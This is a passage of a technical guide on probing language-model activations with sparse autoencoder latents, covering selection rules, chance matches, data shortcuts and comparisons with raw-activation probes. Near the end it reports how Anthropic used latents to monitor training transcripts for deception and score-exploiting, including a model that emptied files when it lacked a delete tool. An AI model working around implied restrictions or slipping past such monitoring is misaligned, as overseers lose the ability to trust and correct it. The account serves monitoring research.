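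L1 selection fits one logistic regression on all the candidate latents and keeps those with the largest weights. Unlike the other rules, it fits the latents together. If three latents fire on the same French texts, a ranking by individual scores may keep all three, while an L1 fit can keep one and fill the other two places with latents that fire on French texts the first one misses.

Gurnee and colleagues compared these rules on neurons. Their measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true positives that it finds). The table gives averages over their models and concepts, taking the best layer each time:

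| Ranking rule | F1 at k = 1 | F1 at k = 8 | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32 |
| L1 selection | 0.818 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal subset search | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 |

The F-statistic compares the difference between the class means with the spread inside each class, so it is a form of standardised difference. On neurons it did no better than the plain difference. L1 selection was slightly worse than the others for a single neuron and the best for eight, as expected from a rule that considers candidates together. Eight neurons chosen at random already reach 0.755.

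Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of selection rules is biased towards the difference of means, because they first cut each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences (50 for the optimal search). The other rules could not select a neuron that this cut had removed. Latents may also differ more in scale than neurons do, so the near-tie between the rules doesn't show that standardising is unnecessary for an SAE.

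For a single latent there is no need for a shortcut. The search by Gao and colleagues, described earlier, tries every latent and keeps the one with the lowest logistic loss:

min over i, w, b of −E[ y log σ(w zᵢ + b) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(w zᵢ + b)) ]

In this formula, σ converts a number into a probability, and E is the average over examples. (The paper's version omits the minus sign.) When the classes are the same size, a useless latent has a loss of about 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. In the example above, B's best loss is 0.675, while increasing *w* can bring A's loss arbitrarily close to zero. This search therefore chooses A without standardising.

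Gao and colleagues used each latent's value before the activation function, when it can still be negative. This makes the test easier to pass. In the toy model from the first section, the dog latent is zero after ReLU on French texts whether or not they are about dogs, so its AUC among French texts is 0.5. Before ReLU, its value is −0.2 for French texts about dogs and −1.2 for plain French texts, so its AUC is 1. A value before ReLU is a linear function of the model's activation, so a high AUC shows that the encoder contains a useful direction, but not that the latent fires on the concept.

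No fitting is needed either if the measure is AUC. A one-latent logistic regression only rescales and shifts the latent's value, which either preserves or reverses the order of the examples, so its AUC is the latent's own AUC, or one minus that if the weight is negative. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* combined the two approaches in its single-latent experiments. It took the 128 latents with the largest differences of means and tested each one separately, so a latent like A would only have to rank in the top 128 to be tested.

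Some researchers rank latents by how much the model's predictions worsen when they set each latent to zero. This needs no labels, but it can favor latents that don't reappear when the SAE is retrained from a different random starting point. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several SAEs on the same activations from different starting points and checked whether the top 50 latents had a close match in another run. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 had none, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. They traced this to a single direction that held most of the variation in the activations. Each SAE had rebuilt that direction from a different set of latents. Two Gemma-2 models, where that direction was less dominant, did not have the problem.

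Delisle and Tan did not test the difference of means, so that method may not have this fault. Their check is still worth using when a second SAE exists for the same layer. If the selected latent has no counterpart in the second SAE, the result reflects one SAE's training run more than the model.

### Binarised latents

Another way to remove differences in scale is to replace each latent's value with 1 if it exceeds a threshold and 0 if not. Gallifant and colleagues did this after pooling over tokens, with a threshold of 1, and reported that it improved their probes.

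The choice of threshold affects each latent's AUC. With a threshold of 0, latent A becomes 1 on every positive and 0 on every negative, so its AUC stays at 1. Latent B becomes 1 on all eight examples, so its AUC falls to 0.5. With a threshold of 1, latent A becomes 0 on the positives at 1.0 and 0.9, and its AUC drops to 0.75, so using a single threshold for all latents can reintroduce the scale problem.

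Binarising also discards information about how strongly a latent fires. When *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* repeated its pooled experiments with the same threshold of 1, the results were worse than with the original values. This conflicts with Gallifant and colleagues' findings, but their method was different because they kept every latent instead of selecting *k* of them. Binarising is most useful for testing whether a latent fires on the concept, and a threshold of 0 is appropriate for that test.

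### How many latents to allow

In published studies, *k* ranges from 1 to more than a thousand, and the choice changes what a good score means. Karvonen and colleagues ran SAEBench with *k* = 1, 2 and 5 but focused on 1, because a single matching latent is the easiest result to interpret.

Testing a single latent can be too strict even when the dictionary is good. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives the example of the concept "is the letter L", which a model might store as "capital L or lowercase L". If half the positives are capitals, a latent that fires only on capital Ls has an AUC of 0.75, while the capital and lowercase latents together reach 1.

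*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* used 16 latents for probes that are easy to inspect and may overfit less, and 128 for better scores. On almost all of its datasets, the AUC kept rising as *k*, the number of latents, went from 1 to 512. The rise was usually smooth, though on a few datasets the AUC jumped sharply at some value of *k*. Tyagi and Heimersheim went up to 1,024 because the earlier gains had begun to taper off at around 512. They wanted a good detector of spam and dishonesty, and for that purpose it doesn't matter how many latents the detector uses.

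A large *k* gives little support to claim 3. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to tell true factual statements from false ones. Probes on a few neurons did badly, and accuracy kept rising until about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90%. They concluded that the probe was probably detecting some pattern of confusion caused by an unexpected ending rather than truth or falsehood.

Choosing the *k* with the best validation score tends to give a large *k*, whatever the dictionary is like. A better way to test whether a few latents isolate the concept is to fix a small *k* in advance and also report the scores for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. SAEBench uses a stricter rule in its absorption test. It starts with one latent and counts each further one as part of the concept only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. A second latent that raised F1 from 0.80 to 0.88 would count, but a third that raised it to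 0.89 would not.

### How SAEBench runs the test

SAEBench uses k-sparse probing to compare ways of training SAEs. Its 35 yes-or-no tasks come from five datasets, which cover professions in short biographies, product categories and sentiment in Amazon reviews, the language of parliamentary proceedings, programming languages, and news topics. Each task has 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples.

The benchmark cuts texts to 128 tokens, leaves out special tokens and padding, and takes each latent's mean over the remaining tokens. Using the maximum instead gave slightly lower accuracy. The benchmark then keeps the *k* latents with the largest difference of means, fits a logistic regression, and averages the test accuracy over the tasks. For code, it drops the first 150 characters of each file because licence notices could reveal the programming language. SAE Bench's software page, *A framework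 for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, gives a command that runs the test on one SAE. The default settings are in eval_config.py.

All the SAEs scored much higher than single entries of the raw activation, which scored 0.65 on the same test with Gemma-2-2B. But the SAEs' scores were close together, so the test did little to distinguish between SAE designs.

Noise is part of the difficulty. Chanin ran the test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. At *k* = 1, accuracy averaged 0.722 with a standard deviation of 0.009, so two single runs would have to differ by 0.035 for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. At *k* = 5, they would have to differ by 0.012.

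A later version of the benchmark uses the 113 datasets from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and sets the L1 penalty by cross-validation. Chanin found it the most reliable of the SAEBench measures in the audit, with a score difference of only 0.004 at *k* = 1 being enough to tell two SAEs apart, but it still did not reliably separate close variants of one SAE design. Because these figures are averages over dozens of tasks, the score for a single concept will usually vary more. Anyone testing one concept should therefore repeat the whole procedure with several random splits of the data and report the spread.

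### Matches by chance

A search through thousands of latents can find one that fits the labels by luck. Suppose that no latent has anything to do with the concept, and that each fires on any given example with probability 1/2. The probability that a particular latent fires on every positive and no negative among *n* examples is (1/2)ⁿ. The reverse pattern, firing on every negative and no positive, is just as likely and would serve the probe equally well. The probability of a perfect match in either direction is therefore 2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 2^(1−n), and the expected number of perfect matches among *W* latents is

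W × 2^(1−n)

For *W* = 16,384, this gives an average of 32 matching latents at *n* = 10 and 0.03 at *n* = 20. The average holds even if the latents are correlated, but the matches then come in clusters, with many in some samples and none in most.

Twenty examples are still too few, because an imperfect match can be just as misleading as a perfect one. Under the same assumptions, an average of between six and seven of the 16,384 latents would classify at least 18 of 20 examples correctly by chance. With 40 examples, the expected number that reach the same 90% accuracy is 0.003.

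Latents that fire rarely are much safer. If a latent fires with probability *p*, and the *n* examples are half positive and half negative, the probability of a perfect match in either direction is

2 × [p(1 − p)]^(n/2)

This is largest at *p* = 1/2, where it equals the earlier formula. The SAE in the spam specification has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 408, so its latents fire on 2.5% of tokens on average. If every latent fired at that rate, the expected number of perfect matches at *n* = 10 would be 0.0003 instead of 32. A match requires the latent to fire on all five examples of one class, which has a probability of about one in a hundred million.

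Some latents fire much more often than average. If just 100 of them fire on half the texts, they alone contribute 0.2 expected matches at *n* = 10. Taking the maximum over tokens also makes latents fire more often. If tokens were independent, a latent that fires on 2.5% of them would fire somewhere in about half of all 27-token texts, the rate at which chance matches are most likely. Real firings tend to cluster, so the texts would have to be somewhat longer to reach that rate.

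On still longer texts, most latents fire somewhere in every example, so separation depends on the order of their values. For a latent that is unrelated to the concept and has no tied values, every order is equally likely. Ten examples can be divided into five positives and five negatives in 252 ways, and two of these give a perfect separation. Among 16,384 unrelated latents, the expected number of perfect matches is 16,384 × 2/252 ≈ 130, four times as many as before. With 20 examples, it is 0.18.

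Rare latents are also less reliable when there are very few positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained some of their probes on only one spam email and 1,750 genuine ones. If each of 16,384 unrelated latents fired on one email in 1,750, about three would fire on the spam email and no genuine ones by chance. With a second spam email, the expected number that fire on both and on no genuine ones is 0.002.

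A latent that matched the training labels by chance should score about 0.5 on new examples, so an untouched test set protects against wrongly concluding that the model represents the concept. The probe can still miss a concept the model does represent if that latent was selected instead of one that responds to the concept.

### A permutation test

A permutation test measures how well the search would do if there were nothing to find. It starts by running the selection and fit on the real labels and recording the cross-validated AUC. Next, it shuffles the labels among the examples, keeping the number of positives the same, and repeats everything: the ranking, the choice of *k* and λ, and the fit. After many shuffles, the p-value is

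(1 + number of shuffles that scored at least as well as the real labels) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If four of 999 shuffles match or beat the real score, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. The model and the SAE need to process each example only once, because shuffling changes the labels and not the latents.

The common mistake is to select the latent using the real labels, then shuffle the labels to test only that latent. Suppose a search over 16,384 unrelated latents finds one that perfectly separates ten long texts into their two classes. If the shuffles test only this latent, it will separate the shuffled classes perfectly in 2 of every 252 shuffles on average, for a p-value of about 0.008. This p-value is too low because it doesn't account for the search. When each shuffle repeats the search, an average of 130 latents will separate the shuffled classes perfectly. If the latents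 are not too strongly correlated, nearly every shuffle will then match the real score, and the p-value will be close to 1.

A small p-value means luck is an unlikely explanation, but the latent may still be responding to something correlated with the concept, such as the length of the text. If the likely confound is the source of the examples, the researcher can shuffle labels only within each source. A latent that merely identifies the source then predicts the shuffled labels as well as the real ones. This works only if some sources contain both classes, because otherwise shuffling within them changes nothing.

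## Inspecting the selected latents and finding faults in the data

After fitting a probe, a researcher needs to find out what it responds to. This is easier with an SAE probe than with a raw-activation probe, because the SAE probe's score is a sum over a few latents, and the researcher can read the texts that activate each one.

### Reading a fitted probe

Before the conversion to a probability, the probe's score for a text is w₁z₁ + … + w_k z_k + b, so latent *i* contributes exactly wᵢzᵢ. Suppose a spam probe uses three latents, with b = −0.8, and one email gives these values:

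| What the latent responds to | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitations to click a link | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Prices and discounts | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Greetings by first name | 3 | −0.7 | −2.1 |

The score is 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62. Without the link latent, the score would be −1.9 and the probability 0.13, so the probe classifies this email as spam mostly because of the link. Averaging the contributions over many emails shows which latents matter most. Latents that ranked high but got a weight of zero are also worth inspecting, because they may duplicate another latent.

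The next step is to read the texts on which each latent fires most, both among the probe's own examples and in a large general corpus. For example, a latent that fires on question marks might look like a detector of polite everyday requests if every question in the probe's training data is a polite everyday request. The general corpus would show it firing on exam papers and interviews too. Smith and colleagues warn that small activations often don't seem interpretable, so it also helps to read some texts on which the latent fires weakly.

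### Machine-written descriptions

Reading texts for 128 latents is tedious, so researchers usually have a language model describe the latents. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, gave the language model ten random phrases on which the latent fired and ten on which it didn't, and asked what the first ten had in common. Smith and colleagues used the texts on which the latent fired most strongly, a sample from each lower level of firing, and some random texts on which the latent didn't fire.

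They then scored each description by giving the language model new texts without their latent values and having it estimate from the description how strongly the latent would fire on each. The score is the Spearman correlation between the estimates and the true values, which is 1 when both rank the texts in the same order.

The average score of an SAE's latent descriptions can be misleading. Suppose 99 latents each fire on 0.1% of tokens and have descriptions scoring 0.9, while one latent fires on half of all tokens and has a description scoring 0.1. The plain average is 0.89, but weighting each latent by how often it fires, as Smith and colleagues recommend, gives 0.23. This matters for probes because selecting latents by difference of means tends to favour those that fire often, since a latent that rarely fires usually has a low mean in both classes. The scores of the selected latents are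 therefore more informative than the average for the whole SAE.

A good average score doesn't show that the SAE found something the model learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a comparison by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs on randomised models and SAEs on trained models had similar average scores in several settings.

Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a description of a latent as a hypothesis. The evidence for it is weak if it comes only from hand-picked examples, and moderate if the description predicts where the latent fires on unseen positives and negatives. Stronger evidence comes from testing the description on hard negatives and from showing that it doesn't fit similar latents equally well.

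Say the description is "offers of cheap medicine". A researcher could collect 40 new texts that fit it and 40 hard negatives, such as news stories about drug prices, choosing them without looking at the latent's values. Three results are worth telling apart:

- The latent fires on 36 of the offers and 4 of the news stories. The description holds up well.
- It fires on 36 and 30. The description is too narrow, and the latent probably responds to medicine or prices in general.
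- It fires on 12 and 2. The description is too broad, and the latent covers only some kinds of offer.

The hard negatives must suit the concept that the latent is claimed to represent. A latent for grammatical errors should keep firing when the words change but the error remains, while a latent for the word "medicine" need not fire once that word is replaced.

Descriptions can be badly wrong even for latents that predict a concept well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* used GPT-4o to describe the best single latent for each of its tasks. For the task about Italy, that latent had an AUC of 0.989, so it clearly responded to something Italian, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Perhaps the texts behind the description included many papers by Italians. A researcher who discarded latents with irrelevant-sounding descriptions would have lost this one.

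Writing the descriptions from texts similar to the probe's data may help. Jiang and colleagues rewrote all their descriptions using two collections of text, and searches based on the new descriptions worked better on datasets resembling those collections. But such descriptions can repeat any fault in the probe's data, which is another reason to compare them with the general corpus.

### Shortcuts in the examples

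Smith and colleagues found their question-mark latent while building the harmful-intent probe described earlier. In an early version, the harmful prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. One of the latents that best separated the two seemed to respond to question marks. They checked and found that only Alpaca contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. They removed this difference and others in formatting, such as prompts ending in brackets, before training the probes they reported.

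Fixing the data was the right response. Deleting the latent from the probe would have left the shortcut in place for other latents, and for the raw-activation probe, to pick up. (Whether deleting suspicious latents helps a probe on new kinds of input is a separate matter, which comes up later.)

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found a similar shortcut in a dataset of human and ChatGPT-3.5 writing. A single latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. Its description was about statistical and numerical data, but it fired mostly on full stops and other punctuation. The probe read only the last token, which was more likely to be a full stop in the AI texts and a space in the human texts.

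Once a researcher suspects a shortcut, it's easy to work out how much of the score it could explain. If a cue is present in a share *p* of the positives and a share *q* of the negatives, the AUC of the cue alone is

1/2 + (p − q)/2

If 40% of harmless prompts contained a question mark and no harmful prompt did, classifying prompts by question marks alone would give an AUC of 0.7. For a cue that is either present or absent to give an AUC of 0.82, it must be 64 percentage points more common in one class than in the other. If the measured difference in how often prompts end with a full stop is much smaller than that, the latent must also be responding to something else.

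This calculation raises doubts about another case from the same study, where the task was to identify headlines published during the Obama administration. The best latent had an AUC of 0.782 and, according to its description, responds to strings of numbers, often with mathematical notation. If it only registered whether a headline contained such a string, the share of headlines containing one would have to differ by 56 percentage points between the two groups, which seems unlikely. The description may be wrong, as it was for the punctuation latent. Either way, a latent for numbers is poor evidence that the model represents when a headline was published. The study lists it as potentially spurious but doesn't identify the cause.

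The most suspicious latent in the study had an AUC of about 0.99 on three tasks built from different categories of AG News, a collection of news stories, but a single latent can't be a specific detector for each of three different categories. Its description mentions mathematical and programming notation, but the study attributes its success to the length of the texts. Checking whether the same latent ranks first for unrelated concepts is worthwhile because it takes no extra experiments and doesn't depend on the description.

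One less clear case is a task about causality, where the best latent had an AUC of 0.947 and a description about questions, particularly those starting with "Why?". If the concept is "asks about a cause", the word "why" is a legitimate clue, but a probe that relies on it will miss "What made the bridge collapse?" A few hard positives like this, which ask about a cause without using "why", would show whether the latent responds to causes or to the word.

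The spam task has a similar problem. Its best latent has an AUC of 0.907 and a description about text messaging. In the example specification, the training data is emails but the test data also includes text messages, so a latent like this could give very different results on emails and texts.

### Errors in the labels

Latents can also reveal mistakes in the labels. CoLA is a widely used set of English sentences labelled as grammatical or not. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found a latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text and had an AUC of 0.76 against CoLA's labels. Many of the latent's apparent errors looked like mistakes in the labels. For example, CoLA labels "He will can go" as grammatical.

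To check the labels, the researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B to judge 1,000 random CoLA sentences and took the majority vote. The vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. CoLA's creators found 13% disagreement in a similar check with native English speakers.

The 25% figure probably overestimates the labelling errors, because language models may share a bias against unusual but correct sentences, and the latent may have it too. One of the five sentences labelled grammatical on which the latent fired most strongly is "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did." This sentence is old-fashioned but grammatical, so the latent fired in error.

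The study then compared three classifiers with the vote: the single latent, a probe on 128 latents and a raw-activation probe. Overall, all three were about as accurate as the original labels. On the sentences where the vote and the labels disagreed, the single latent did best and the raw-activation probe worst.

This result doesn't show that the latent is a better judge of grammar than the original labels. If the labels match the vote on 75% of sentences, their accuracy is 100% on those and 0% on the rest, which are the disputed sentences. If the latent also has an overall accuracy of 75% and is right on 60% of the disputed sentences, it must be right on only 80% of the undisputed ones, because 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.75. With equal overall accuracy, any gain on the disputed sentences comes with a loss on the others. The latent is still useful for drawing up a list of labels to check.

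### Finding the same faults without an SAE

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that ordinary probes could have been used to find both of the faults it investigated in detail. When the raw-activation probe for the AI-writing dataset was run over a general corpus, the highest-scoring tokens were mostly punctuation, apart from the opening marker mentioned earlier.

For CoLA, they read the sentences that were labelled grammatical but that the raw-activation probe was most confident were ungrammatical. The top five included "In front of them happen" and "Susan hopes herself to sleep". If anything, the errors in this list are clearer than those in the latent's list.

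The reply is less complete for the other cases. The study suggests that running a probe over a corpus might also explain latents like those for Obama headlines and Italy, but doesn't test this. Smith and colleagues think the method would probably have found their question marks, but doubt they would have noticed them using only linear probes unless they had read through the data by hand.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* identifies two remaining advantages of latents. First, they separate factors that a raw-activation probe combines into one score. For example, a harmful-intent probe might add 2 points for threatening content and 1 point for the absence of a question mark. The highest-scoring texts in a large corpus would then be threatening and contain no question marks. A reader would notice the threats but probably not the missing question marks, because most ordinary text has none either.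 In an SAE probe, the two factors can appear as two latents with separate weights.

The second advantage is convenience, since websites such as Neuronpedia already have descriptions and top examples for many public SAEs. Smith and colleagues point out that the SAE doesn't have to come from the model under study, because the fault is in the data. If a large model has no SAE, a researcher could run the dataset through a smaller model that has one before training a probe on the large model.

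Language models can also look for shortcuts directly. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads small batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that have no logical connection to the task. It writes each pattern as short code that returns true or false for any text. A researcher can then count how often a rule such as "contains a question mark" holds in each class and apply the AUC formula above. The code defines each pattern exactly, which avoids vague or wrong descriptions. But the language model has to propose a pattern before it can be tested, whereas a ranking of latents starts from what separates the classes.

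### Searching for unknown concepts

Finding a question-mark latent differs from detecting harmful intent because nobody had named question marks in advance. Peng and colleagues base their case for SAEs on this difference. In probing and steering (changing activations to influence a model's output), the researcher supplies the concept, and simple methods usually do better than SAEs. The goal of discovery is to find the concept, which may be a familiar one, such as surprise, as long as the researcher didn't know beforehand that it was relevant.

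One of their main examples is a study by Movva and colleagues of what makes people click on headlines. Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical summaries of the texts, selected latents that predicted the number of clicks, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis of the form "headlines that mention X get more clicks". This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting a language model did, and human raters found them more helpful.

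Peng and colleagues argue that unreliable latents do less harm in discovering hypotheses than in probing. If a latent for surprise misses half of the surprising headlines, a probe that depends on it will miss them too. In discovery, the latent only has to give the researcher the idea. The researcher can then label the headlines for surprise directly and test the hypothesis without the latent. This guards against false leads, but it can't recover a concept that no latent suggested.

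Jiang and colleagues give a good example of the whole process. They looked for pairs of latents that fire together in the training data of Tulu-3, an open chat model, measuring the association by normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = ln[ p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)) ] / −ln p(i, j)

Here p(i) is the share of examples on which latent *i* fires, and p(i, j) is the share on which latents *i* and *j* both fire. The result is 0 for latents that fire independently and 1 for latents that always fire together. If two latents each fire on 2% of examples and both fire on 1.5%, the result is 0.86. To avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", they kept only pairs whose descriptions had dissimilar meanings.

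In 10,000 examples, latents for mathematics and lists in the prompt correlated with a latent for "hope" in the answer, because many answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". A language model asked to find correlations in the same data did not find this one.

An SAE with 65,536 latents has about two billion pairs of latents, so some will match by chance. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested Tulu-3 itself on new prompts they wrote. The model had learned to use the phrase, especially on problems with several parts and a named character, and sometimes on coding problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same base model, never used it. The phrase came from a formatting instruction used to generate the training data, and Tulu-3's own paper mentions that instruction.

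The strongest objection to the discovery argument is that a language model may do just as well without an SAE. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compared the two approaches on finding differences between pairs of models, using both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. One method had a language model list the differences between each pair of answers, then grouped and summarised them. The other looked for latents that fired more often on one model's answers. On 500 further prompts, the differences found by the two methods were about equally common and equally reliable.

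The language model's findings were more general. It reported that a new version of Gemini used tables to organise information, while the SAE method found more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the language model found that one modified model gave much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. Neither method detected that another model had been trained to assume its user was female, but that assumption rarely showed in its answers.

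These results weaken the general claim that SAEs are especially good at discovery, but they are less relevant to finding faults in a probe's training data, where a report of extra pipe characters may be exactly what the researcher needs. SAEs also seem well suited to finding rare patterns, because they count every latent on every text. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 others. The SAE method recovered the combinations, while the language model found them only in some orderings of the texts. It was a 2025 model, however, and newer ones may be more consistent.

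AI companies have begun to use latents to search for unexpected behaviour. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic describes how it monitored transcripts from the model's training. It first found latents for chosen concepts, including deception, distress and exploiting flaws in a task's scoring. It then added latents that staff had noticed while reading transcripts, so only part of the search was for concepts that nobody had specified.

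Anthropic flagged a transcript if a latent's highest value was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those with an uninteresting explanation, such as the model reading a text about deception. Staff read the most worrying of the remaining transcripts. The sorting and reading are essential because a threshold like this flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for every latent.

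In one flagged transcript, the task involved deleting files, but because of a bug the model had no tool for this, so it emptied the files instead. A latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired while the model considered this workaround. The solution was valid, so checking only the result would have missed the workaround. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding it might teach the model to ignore implied restrictions.

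Latents were less helpful for explaining why some unwanted behaviour became more common during training. Anthropic struggled to trace the changes to particular latents, partly because a latent's effect on behaviour often changed as training went on. Sometimes a simple text search of the training data for key phrases or commands found the examples that had encouraged the behaviour.

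## Comparing the probe with one trained on the raw activations

Reading the latents shows what an SAE probe responds to, but not whether the SAE was worth using. A probe trained on the raw activations from the same examples may detect the concept as well with less work. Researchers disagree about how often the SAE probe does better.

### What latents could add

An SAE computes its code from the activation and nothing else, so the code cannot contain information about a concept that the activation lacks. If *C* is the label, *h* the activation and *z* the code, then

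I(C; z) ≤ I(C; h)

where I is mutual information. In practice the code usually contains less, because the SAE fails to rebuild part of the activation. With unlimited examples and no restriction on the form of the probe, the best raw-activation probe would be at least as good as the best SAE probe.

In practice, probes are usually linear and learn from limited examples, and latents could help with both restrictions. Suppose the label is "has at least one of the three concepts" in the toy model from the first section, and there are three texts: a plain French text with activation (2, 0), a non-French question about dogs with (−1.2, 0), and a text with none of the concepts, with (0, 0). The two positives lie on opposite sides of the negative, so a linear probe on the raw activations ranks one above it and the other below, and its AUC is 0.5. The SAE's codes for the texts are (2, 0, 0), (0, 0.72,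 0.72) and (0, 0, 0). Summing the entries of each code gives 2, 1.44 and 0, which separates the positives from the negative perfectly. A single ReLU latent could not do this, but a non-linear probe on the raw activations could, so a fair comparison should include some non-linear probes.

The number of examples matters more in practice. An activation in Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 entries. With only 20 examples, a linear probe on the raw activations can almost always fit any labels, even random ones, so the examples alone don't determine which direction it learns. If one latent out of 16,384 tracks the concept, 20 examples may be enough to find it. Under the coin-flip assumptions of the section on selecting latents, only 0.03 unrelated latents would match the labels by chance on average. Wrong labels should also do less damage, because a probe on one latent has little freedom to fit them.

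This advantage would come from the SAE's training on a huge number of unlabelled activations. The resulting dictionary gives the probe a short list of directions to try first. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* calls this an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others.

If this is right, SAE probes should do as well as raw-activation probes, or slightly worse, when good examples are plentiful, and should outperform them as examples become fewer or labels worse. The advantage should appear on new test examples, across many concepts, and against a raw-activation probe that reads the same tokens. An advantage that is just as large with a thousand clean examples would need another explanation, such as a weak baseline.

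### The test on 113 tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, looked for such a lead on its 113 tasks. It trained five kinds of probe on the raw activations:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most
- nearest neighbours, which labels a text like the most similar training examples
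- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

Each method had ten settings to choose from. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on 16 or 128 latents, using SAEs of three widths. The test sets had 1,945 examples on average.

The study asks whether a researcher who already has the five baselines would gain anything from adding SAE probes. For each task, it picks the method with the best validation AUC and records that method's test AUC, first with only the baselines available and then with the SAE probes added. The difference is the gain from having SAE probes. It can be negative, as in this made-up case:

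| Method | Validation AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on raw activations | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbours on raw activations | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| SAE probe | 0.93 | 0.89 |

If the SAE probe is not an option, the researcher picks logistic regression and gets a test score of 0.90. Adding the SAE probe to the options lowers the score to 0.89, a gain of −0.01, because the researcher picks it for a validation score that was partly luck. Picking the method by its test score would hide this kind of loss, because an extra method could then never lower the result.

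With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the rule picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. The information argument implies such a small loss when examples are plentiful.

The rule may put SAEs at a slight disadvantage, since adding several SAE probes at once makes it more likely that one is chosen because it scored well by chance. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* acknowledges this and also compares the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, finding that the SAE probe still does worse on average.

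The study then made the tasks harder with scarce data, unbalanced classes and noisy labels. It reduced the training set in 20 steps from 1,024 examples to two. It varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, using the same share in the training and test sets. It also flipped up to half of the training labels at random but left the test labels unchanged. The average gain from SAE probes was close to zero or negative throughout.

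The rule picked SAE probes more often under these conditions, for up to 40 tasks at a time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because several methods reach a perfect validation AUC when there are very few examples, and the study broke ties in favour of the SAE probe. The rule also picked SAE probes more often when one class was very rare, but this again did not raise the average test score.

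The rule fails under label noise because the validation labels are wrong too. The study instead compared logistic regression on the raw activations with a single SAE probe that used 128 latents from the SAE of width 16,384. The SAE probe had the higher test AUC on a fair number of individual tasks, but it was worse on average and performed poorly as the noise increased. This is the opposite of what the inductive bias should produce, and suggests that the CoLA latent from the previous section, which did well on disputed labels, was an exception.

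The results were similar on Llama-3.1-8B. SAE probes gave no average gain in standard conditions or with scarce data, unbalanced classes or noisy labels, although they did clearly better on a few tasks. The Llama result is weaker evidence against SAEs because the study used only one SAE for that model, and it had a low L0.

The SAE designs published up to the end of 2024 didn't change the outcome, though better ones might. The study compared eight designs on Gemma-2-2B, from the ReLU design of October 2023 to the Matryoshka design of December 2024, which trains nested groups of latents so that the first ones learn general concepts. Scores rose slightly with publication date, but the trend was not statistically significant, and the rise was much smaller than the variation between tasks.

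### How far the negative result reaches

The study used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which may favour the raw-activation probes. If a concept has a dedicated latent at layer 12 but is represented only weakly across many latents at layer 20, a raw-activation probe at layer 20 can still combine the weak signals, while a probe on 16 latents misses most of them. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, the neutrino study from the first section, one latent at layer 2 detected the depth of an event in the detector with an AUC of 0.986, while the best latent at layer 8 reached only 0.598. Letting both kinds of probe choose among several layers would remove this possible bias.

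*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* points out that even latents matching the model's true directions might give only a mild advantage, because linear probes on raw activations already work well. In that case, equal performance from the two probes wouldn't show that the latents are wrong. The paper suggests testing how much such latents help on models whose true directions are known, such as small models trained on board games.

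Another way is to use artificial data. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations of 768 numbers from 16,384 known directions, with about 34 present in each activation. They made the directions fire together in realistic ways, including a hierarchy in which a specific concept, like a breed of dog, can occur only when the general concept does. They then trained SAEs on these activations with 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of directions, because SAEs on real models probably have too few latents too.

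Logistic probes on the raw activations reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent directions, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE design, Matryoshka. If a concept were present in 500 of 100,000 activations, the raw-activation probes, at their average precision of 0.98 and recall of 0.968, would find 484 of the 500, with ten false alarms. A latent with precision and recall both at 0.88 would find 440, with 60 false alarms.

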